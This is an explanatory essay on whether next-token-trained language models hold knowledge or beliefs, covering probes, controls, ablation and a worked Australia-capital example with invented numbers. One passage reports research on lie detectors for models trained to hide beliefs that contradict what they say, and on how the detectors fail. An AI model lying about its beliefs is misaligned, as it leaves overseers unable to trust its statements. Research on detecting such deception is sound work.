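(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.8

If the text then turns to goldfish, the probability of "months" is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.65. It would have been 0.2 without the remark about bats. The calculation is the same as for a process with a hidden state, which here is the kind of writer.

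To use the remark about bats, a model has to link "bats can see" to "months" as things the same people write. The linked statements happen to be true, but nothing in the calculation labels them as true. A model could predict the text equally well by treating them as what one group says and the myths as what another group says.

A general marker for truth would become useful where a model can work out an answer that it has rarely read. To predict an unfamiliar sum in a textbook, it helps to calculate the right answer and to recognise that the author usually gets sums right. The calculation should count for less when predicting a struggling pupil's homework. Training on such text can favour a marker that means "correct" across many questions. It is unclear how strong this effect is for history or goldfish, where a model mostly relies on what it has read.

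### Modelling the writer

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, used an artificial encyclopedia to test the idea that a language model infers who wrote a text. A third of the encyclopedia's writers believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and a third believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article had one writer, and nothing in the text identified that writer.

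Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 of these articles. After five tokens, a linear probe could identify the type of author from the network's hidden state 98% of the time. The network also used this information. When Andreas set its initial hidden state to the average for the first type of author, 89% of the text it generated matched that type's beliefs.

The encyclopedia contained no evidence about which authors were right, so the network couldn't learn this. Andreas concludes that if a model is trained on text by people with incompatible beliefs, one shouldn't expect the model as a whole to believe or disbelieve a statement. The beliefs belong to the authors it models in a particular context.

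Someone who replies this way accepts much of the second premise but still resists the conclusion. A model that represents what different people believe about goldfish has learned something about the world, because those people are part of it, but it hasn't necessarily learned about goldfish.

Real models seem to do more than repeat the most common answer. Andreas discusses TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers online are wrong. With an ordinary prompt, the models answered truthfully about 38% of the time, and larger models were wrong more often than smaller ones, as one would expect if they were better at predicting typical text. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the figure to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%, although none of the prompts gave information about the questions themselves.

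So the models had linked many of the right answers together and could produce them when the context suggested a reliable writer. This is equally consistent with a marker for truth and a marker for what someone like Professor Smith would say. The models were still wrong 42% of the time with the better prompt, and all of them are now old.

### Looking for a truth feature

A truth feature would be something in a model's hidden states that separates true statements from false ones on any subject. A probe that works on labelled sentences hasn't necessarily found one. In the goldfish corpus, a probe could succeed by detecting what scientific writers say. A probe could also succeed by detecting unusual sentences, if most of the false sentences it was trained on were unusual.

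Detecting a model's lies poses a related problem, because it requires identifying what the model believes as well as what it says. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) evaluated four lie detectors: another model that judged the written chain of thought, a method that used the probabilities of the model's answers, and two probes on the model's hidden states. When a prompt gave the model a reason to lie, all four worked better on more capable models, across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters.

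Cooney also tested the lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. Both probes and the method based on probabilities did much worse. The judge that read the chain of thought still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest statements). Part of that success came from how the models were chosen, since Cooney had used the chain of thought to verify their beliefs. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

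The drop may have occurred because the probes had partly learned to recognise a model playing a liar. A prompt that asks for lies changes the kind of speaker the model has to imitate, and that change could be easier to detect than a conflict between a statement and a belief. This explanation would fit with the pressure to model writers, but the drop alone doesn't establish it.

Behavioural evidence gives more support to the view that models have beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) asked models about the same facts in several related ways and found that larger models passed its consistency checks more often. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a hidden belief from some of a model's outputs and used it to predict others. The method worked better on more capable models, and they conclude that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having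 beliefs.

However, a model that always answered as a firm believer in the goldfish myth would be consistent but wrong. These studies make it harder to say that models have nothing like beliefs, but they can't show that next-token training makes any such beliefs true. Assistants have also usually had post-training, which can reward them for giving one consistent answer.

### What a state is about

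When a model continues a casual text about goldfish memory with "seconds", it has predicted well. Whether it has also made a mistake about goldfish depends on whether anything inside it represents goldfish. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) applies a theory on which what a state represents depends partly on the function it acquired through evolution or learning.

They set two conditions. The state must carry information about the thing through some causal connection, and evolution or learning must have selected it because it carries that information. Smoke meets only the first condition. It carries information about fire but has no function, so it can't misrepresent fire. A neuron that evolved to detect edges can misrepresent what is there, because it sometimes fires when there is no edge.

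Language models plausibly meet the first condition through the people who wrote their training text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, and their thoughts about it depend on what others have told them. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a model as one more link in a chain of testimony like this. Bender and Koller would reply that people connect some other words directly to things and use those words to understand the rest, and that a model trained only on text can't do this.

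The training objective matters for the second condition. If a state's only function is to help predict tokens, its success depends only on the text. A state that leads the model to write "seconds" in a casual text about a goldfish's memory has fulfilled that function, so it hasn't misrepresented the goldfish's memory. It could be wrong only about how the text continues. On this theory, the argument from objective to ignorance is close to correct for that state, though for a subtler reason than the usual one. The model may hold plenty of information about goldfish without representing it as information about goldfish.

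Post-training can add other functions. If the reward comes from human judges who prefer accurate answers, training favours states that help the model say true things. If the model still tells a user that a goldfish's memory lasts for seconds, it has failed by a standard that depends on how long goldfish actually remember things. The first premise of the argument is also false for this model, because it was not trained only to predict tokens.

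But judges can prefer only what they believe to be accurate. If they believe the myth that a goldfish's memory lasts only seconds, the reward favours "seconds", and one could argue that the state's function is to track what judges accept. This argument is weaker when the reward comes from a program that checks arithmetic, since its verdict depends on the sum and not on anyone's opinion.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training alone can sometimes be enough. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model can save parameters by representing the situation instead of memorising the descriptions. In a board game, tracking the board is a good way to predict the next move. The cross-entropy loss doesn't itself reward a compact summary, so this argument depends on the model's limited capacity and on how training proceeds. The argument works less well for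 myths. The kind of writer best explains the goldfish texts, so the argument gives more support for states about writers than for states about fish.

Under the theory, a feature's function depends on why training produced it. If circuit sharing produced an Othello feature for a square that doesn't affect the next move, the feature may still have the function of tracking that square. A probe on the finished model can't show whether it has that function.

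Some critics doubt that the proposal achieves much. Its defenders say that a state can have content without the system understanding anything, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding is worth if it isn't evidence of understanding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that the kind of grounding that matters here is a connection to things in the world, but argues that the problem remains unsolved. A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's Brains Blog summary of the paper objects that people also tune simple industrial controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour. If that is enough for content, then content is a much weaker property than belief.

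The summary also raises the possibility that a model's states have content that matches no human concept. Pre-training might give a model a state for something like "what careful writers say about goldfish", which lies somewhere between a belief about writers and a belief about goldfish. Post-training for accuracy could then reward the model for relying on that state, and the model would give true answers wherever careful writers are right.

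## How to infer what a model knows, given its objective

Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a higher probability than "Canberra" after the text "lol the capital of Australia is". This comparison is a poor test of whether the model knows the capital, in any of the several senses "know" can have here, although many people would conclude that it doesn't.

### Decoding, use and transfer

Researchers can make three different claims about a piece of information in a model.

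| Claim | Test | What a success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding: the information can be read from a hidden state | Train a probe and try it on new examples | Whether the model's output depends on the information |
| Use: the model relies on the information | Remove or change the information and see how the predictions change | What the information does in the computation, and whether it helps with other tasks |
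| Transfer: the model can apply the information to a new task | Teach a task that depends on the information, from a few examples, and test new cases | How the model represents the information |

Neuroscientists have also had to distinguish between information they can decode from brain activity and information the brain uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from signals in broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object.

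Evidence of use can also mislead. When researchers briefly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, its song falls apart at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. The sudden silencing also disrupts other circuits, so it exaggerates what the region contributes. Removing an attention head from a language model can lead to the opposite error, because later components partly compensate and the output may change less than the head's normal role would suggest.

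A model can use information in its original task and still fail to transfer it to other tasks. Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe tests for transfer, so a model can score low on it even when the information can be decoded from its representations.

### Why a true answer can have a low probability

A true answer can have a low probability because people usually write something else, as with the goldfish myth. It can also lose probability to other ways of saying the same thing. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but when they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" had the higher probability.

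For example, suppose the model gives "USA" a probability of 0.5, "United States" 0.3, "Canada" 0.02 and "U.S. of A." 0.001. The three names for the right country have a total probability of about 0.8, but "U.S. of A." is still only one-twentieth as likely as "Canada".

To correct for this, Holtzman and colleagues divide by how likely the answer is after a neutral prompt:

score = p(answer | question) / p(answer | neutral prompt)

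If the neutral prompt gives "U.S. of A." a probability of 0.00001 and "Canada" 0.002, their scores are 100 and 10, so the right answer scores higher. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, this scoring method raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%.

But on an easier set of science questions, the correction lowered the same model's accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. Many of the right answers were stock phrases, such as a standard description of how clouds form. These phrases are likely after almost any prompt, and dividing by that likelihood removes information that helped identify the right answer.

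Another approach is to score the same words every time. GPT-3 assigned a log probability of about −16 to "it was 3 AM" as the reason a bar closed, and about −20 to "it was 3:30AM", though the two explanations are equally good. When Holtzman and colleagues put the reason first and scored "the bar closed" instead, both log probabilities were about −12.

Competition between wordings doesn't always matter. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a simple check. If the total probability of everything other than the listed answers is smaller than the gap between the top two answers, other wordings can't change which one is more probable. For example, if the listed answers have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25, only 0.15 is left. Adding all of it to the second answer would raise that answer to only 0.40.

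The same problem arises in studies of grammar. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) treat a sentence's probability as the product of how likely people are to express its message and how likely they are to express it in that form. GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge". Only the second is grammatical, but people rarely write about several moons.

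Researchers tested GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B on pairs of English sentences with nearly the same message, where only one sentence was grammatical. The models gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability about 80% of the time. Across the pooled sentences, however, no probability cutoff separated the grammatical and ungrammatical ones well. Even after adjusting for length and word frequency, a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time. So a low probability is much more informative when the comparison sentence differs only in the property of interest.

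### Asking the model

A researcher can ask the model directly instead of reading its probabilities. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the two methods on six models. For example, a researcher could check whether "are" was more likely than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote the phrase and ask the model which word should come next.

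Hu and Levy found that asking a model about a sentence and reading the probabilities it assigns often gave different results, and that reading the probabilities nearly always worked better. The two methods agreed less as the question moved further from next-word prediction. They conclude that a wrong answer doesn't prove the model lacks the knowledge, since the model also has to understand the question and report on the sentence.

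Newer models complicate the advice to prefer probabilities. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models on grammar. Probabilities were more accurate than answers to questions in models below 70 billion parameters, but less accurate in models at or above that size. The two methods agreed only weakly, with a score of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

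Song and colleagues also checked whether a model's answers report its own probabilities. If so, the answers should match that model's probabilities more closely than those of a near-identical model, such as one trained from a different random seed. The researchers found that the match was no closer.

This is unsurprising given the training objectives. Next-token prediction rewards a model for predicting what a person would say about a sentence, and post-training usually rewards answers that are correct or that people like. Neither rewards the model for describing its own probabilities, so a researcher should treat a stated answer and a probability as separate measurements.

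### Probes that find too much or too little

A successful probe may have found a by-product, such as the Othello squares that don't affect the next move. Some by-products are present without any training. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a molecule generator rather than a language model. The probe predicted how drug-like a molecule was with a score of 0.586, but it also scored 0.581 on an untrained network with random parameters. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so it had learned something that this probe couldn't detect.

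A probe may fail because it was applied in the wrong place. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), probes for a word's meaning did well when applied to the word itself, but no better than chance when applied to the other words in the sentence.

The choice of layer matters too. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) steered six models towards tasks such as giving a word's opposite. The steering vector was the average difference between hidden states with worked examples of the task and hidden states without them. Steering worked best in layers 2 to 8, but the output head decoded the right answer only from about layer 28 onwards. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though the output head couldn't decode the answer at any layer. A small nonlinear probe decoded it in five of those ten.

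The other five are harder to interpret. Nadaf looked for the answer in hidden states computed without the steering vector. The vector carries information about the task, so the model may not have worked out the answer until the vector was added. The result is a good reason to doubt that a failed probe means the answer is absent, but it doesn't establish that the answer was there before the vector was added.

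### Controls for probes

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes to sort the evidence given to a model into three classes. Their accuracy ranged from 69% to 91% across 13 models. With shuffled labels, it fell to chance (33%).

Shuffling the labels at random is a weaker control than it seems. Shuffled labels follow no rule, so almost any probe trained on them will score at chance on new examples. The control mainly catches faulty procedures, such as testing a probe on the examples used to train it.

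Hewitt and Liang proposed a stricter control in 2019. They give each word one random label and keep it wherever the word appears, so a probe can learn these labels by memorising words. A probe trained on the real labels has to score higher than one trained on the random labels. Nadaf used this control on a probe for the typical colours of objects. In all six models, the right colour was among the probe's top ten predictions more than 82% of the time, but none of these results passed the control. There are few common colours, so a probe can score well by predicting the most frequent ones.

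A control has to rule out the specific shortcut a probe could be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested probes that predicted success from a hidden state. These probes could have relied on the state's position in the text, because some positions had higher success rates than others, so the control shuffled labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still beat this control by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

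Giving each word a random label makes little sense when probing for letters, because a word's spelling is fixed. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* instead tests its probes on words that were not in the probes' training data.

None of these controls detects a probe that tracks a related property instead of the target. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) built artificial hidden states in which a target property and an irrelevant one each had a direction. As the two directions overlapped more, the standard probes became far more sensitive to the irrelevant property, by 0.83 to 0.87 on the study's measure, but their accuracy changed by at most 0.03. To detect this problem, a researcher has to change only the irrelevant property and see whether the probe's output changes.

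Another control is to make the property useless for the task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) did this with synthetic data and found that probes could still extract the property with high accuracy. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't show that a task needs the property.

### Removing a feature

To test whether a model uses information, researchers have to change its hidden state. Many delete the single direction that a probe found and measure how much worse the model does, but this method often fails. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained a new probe after each deletion and recovered the original accuracy, because the information was still present in other directions.

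For example, suppose the hidden state holds the same value twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second. The model's performance collapses if it was using the first copy and stays the same if it was using the second, so neither result shows whether the model needs y.

Jiang had trained the models to output the same property that the probes read, so the models had to represent it somewhere. Yet on two of the three tasks, they lost less than 5% of their accuracy when one direction was deleted. Jiang then deleted directions one after another until new probes failed or 100 were gone. On nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, the models lost between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance. They lost less than 4% when the same number of random directions was deleted.

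A probe may be most accurate at one layer even though deleting the direction it finds does the most damage at another. In a 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, a probe trained to track the depth of nested brackets was most accurate at layer 11, but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7.

Removing too much is also a risk. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated a 2021 experiment that removed grammatical information from BERT. They compared the original method, which also deletes directions repeatedly, with newer ones that delete far fewer. BERT identified the right word 94.1% of the time before any deletion, and the table gives its accuracy afterwards.

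| Information removed | Original method | Random directions, same number | Newer method | Random directions, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

In the first two rows, the original method did severe damage, but random deletions did even more. The original method used more than 760 projections in each case, while the newer one used at most 45. With the newer method, removing grammar always did more damage than random deletion. When the researchers gave the correct grammatical labels back to the model, its accuracy returned to about 97%, further evidence that the missing grammar had caused the drop.

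### A procedure

These checks fit together in the following order:

1. List the objectives used to train the model, from first to last.
2. Estimate what the information is worth to each objective, and at which positions.
3. Choose what to score (a token, a word or a set of wordings) and which positions and layers to probe.
4. Write down what each test should find if the model has the information and if it doesn't.
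5. Test for decoding, use and transfer separately, each with its own control.
6. Repeat the tests on a model trained with another objective.

The second step can be partly empirical. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured how sensitive the next-token loss is to the directions a probe finds. They calculate the share of the squared gradient that lies along those directions and compare it with the share expected for random ones:

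engagement = log₂(share along the probe's directions / share along random directions)

Suppose ten random directions would capture 0.5% of the gradient on average, and a probe's ten directions capture 2%. The probe's directions capture four times as much, so its engagement is log₂ 4 = 2. The researchers then subtract the engagement of a control probe trained on random labels.

One study followed 12 linguistic properties through the training of two Pythia models. The loss's sensitivity to a property first peaked before the probe's score rose most steeply for 11 of the properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. For some properties, the loss became sensitive again much later, after the probe's score had levelled off, so you can't tell from a steady probe score whether training is still affecting a property.

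### Does the model know Australia's capital?

In this example, where all numbers are invented, a base model (one with no post-training) gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.40 and "Canberra" 0.10 after "lol the capital of Australia is". The claim to test is that this preference for "Sydney" shows the model does not know Australia's capital.

The base model was trained only to predict what writers say next, token by token. Preferring "Sydney" may therefore be a success by the standard of its training, although it would be a failure for an assistant rewarded for correct answers.

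Suppose Australia's capital comes up once in every 10 million tokens of training text, and knowing it reduces the model's loss by 2 nats each time. That lowers the average loss by only 0.0000002 nats per token. But in 10 trillion tokens, the fact comes up a million times, so a large model has probably learned it.

Now suppose that people who write "lol the capital of Australia is" name Sydney four times as often as Canberra. A perfect predictor would give "Sydney" four times the probability of "Canberra", exactly as this model does. If 90% of models that have the fact would give "Sydney" the higher probability here, and 95% of models that lack the fact would do the same, the observation is only very weak evidence that this model lacks it. Someone who was 90% confident that the model had the fact should now be 89.5% confident.

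The tokeniser might split "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra", so the researcher has to score the whole word. The researcher also has to include other wordings of each answer, such as lowercase forms, since casual writers often skip capital letters. Adding the probabilities of "canberra" (0.04) and "actually Canberra" (0.06) brings the right answer to 0.20, and adding "sydney" (0.08) brings the wrong one to 0.48. Competition between wordings therefore explains part of the gap, but "Sydney" is still well ahead.

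The last token of each city's name is the natural place to probe, because by then the model has combined the tokens of the whole name. The researcher should try a range of layers, because the best one isn't known in advance.

**Predictions.** The researcher writes down the two middle columns before running anything. The last column gives the invented results.

| Test | If the model has the fact | If it doesn't | Result |
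|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with "lol my favourite city in Australia is" | "Capital" helps Canberra much more than Sydney | It helps both about equally | Canberra rises from 0.01 to 0.10, Sydney from 0.36 to 0.40 |
| Put the sentence in an encyclopedia article | Canberra overtakes Sydney | Sydney stays ahead | Canberra 0.85, Sydney 0.03 |
| Probe city names for being a capital | Canberra is a capital and Sydney isn't | The probe can't tell, or picks Sydney | "Capital" in 19 of 20 sentences for Canberra, 2 of 20 for Sydney |
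| Remove that information at "Canberra" | Related predictions change | They change no more than after random deletions | "Prime minister" falls from 0.12 to 0.04, or to 0.11 after random deletions |
| Teach a made-up word for capitals | The model applies it to Canberra | The model guesses | Canberra 0.90, Sydney 0.15 |

The first two tests need only the model's output. Both keep the answer the same and change the prompt, so any disadvantage from how the tokeniser splits "Canberra" mostly cancels out. The word "capital" makes Canberra ten times as likely and barely affects Sydney. In an encyclopedia article, where writers usually get capitals right, the model gives the right answer. These results already count strongly against the original claim.

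**Decoding.** In most countries the capital is also the largest city, so a probe trained on Paris, London and Tokyo might learn to detect large, famous cities. It would then classify Sydney as a capital. The researcher should include pairs from countries where the capital isn't the largest city, such as Ankara and Istanbul or Brasília and São Paulo, and leave every Australian city out of the training data. The test sentences shouldn't give the answer away. "She flew to Canberra on Tuesday" is suitable, but a sentence about the Australian parliament isn't.

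Twenty sentences about Canberra test the probe on only one city. A probe that is wrong about one city in ten could still be right about Canberra, so the researcher should also report its accuracy on other held-out capitals.

A model can use the fact that Canberra is a capital to predict the next words. After "She flew to Canberra, where she met the", "prime minister" is more likely than it would be after most other city names. To test whether the model uses this fact, the researcher removes the information at "Canberra", confirms that a new probe can no longer find it, and compares the effect with that of random deletions. In this example, the probability of "prime minister" falls by two thirds, so the model was using the information for this prediction. It might still retrieve "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is" by a different route, which would need a separate intervention to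 test.

To test transfer, the researcher fine-tunes the model on 100 sentences that call capitals "zorbs" and other cities "plims", with no Australian examples. The sentences again have to distinguish being a capital from being a large city. If the model had called Sydney a zorb, it might have generalised from size, even though the probe could detect capital status in its hidden states.

**Another objective.** Finally, the researcher rewards a copy of the model for correct answers to geography questions, none of which are about Australia. When asked for Australia's capital, the copy then answers "Canberra" 97% of the time. The reward can't have taught it this fact. The model had already learned it during next-token training, and the reward changed how the model uses it. To test whether practice with the question format was enough to cause this change, the researcher could train a second copy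 on the same questions with random rewards.

Given these results, the model has the fact in all three senses, and it prefers "Sydney" because it predicts that casual writers would say it. The tests can't show whether the model represents a fact about the city or a fact about what careful writers call the city, because both would produce the same results.

The results would have supported the original claim if "Sydney" had remained more likely than "Canberra" in the encyclopedia article, the word "capital" had not made "Canberra" more likely, and the rewarded copy had still answered "Sydney", while the model passed the same tests for Turkey and Brazil. The tests would then have worked where the model had the information and failed only for Australia.
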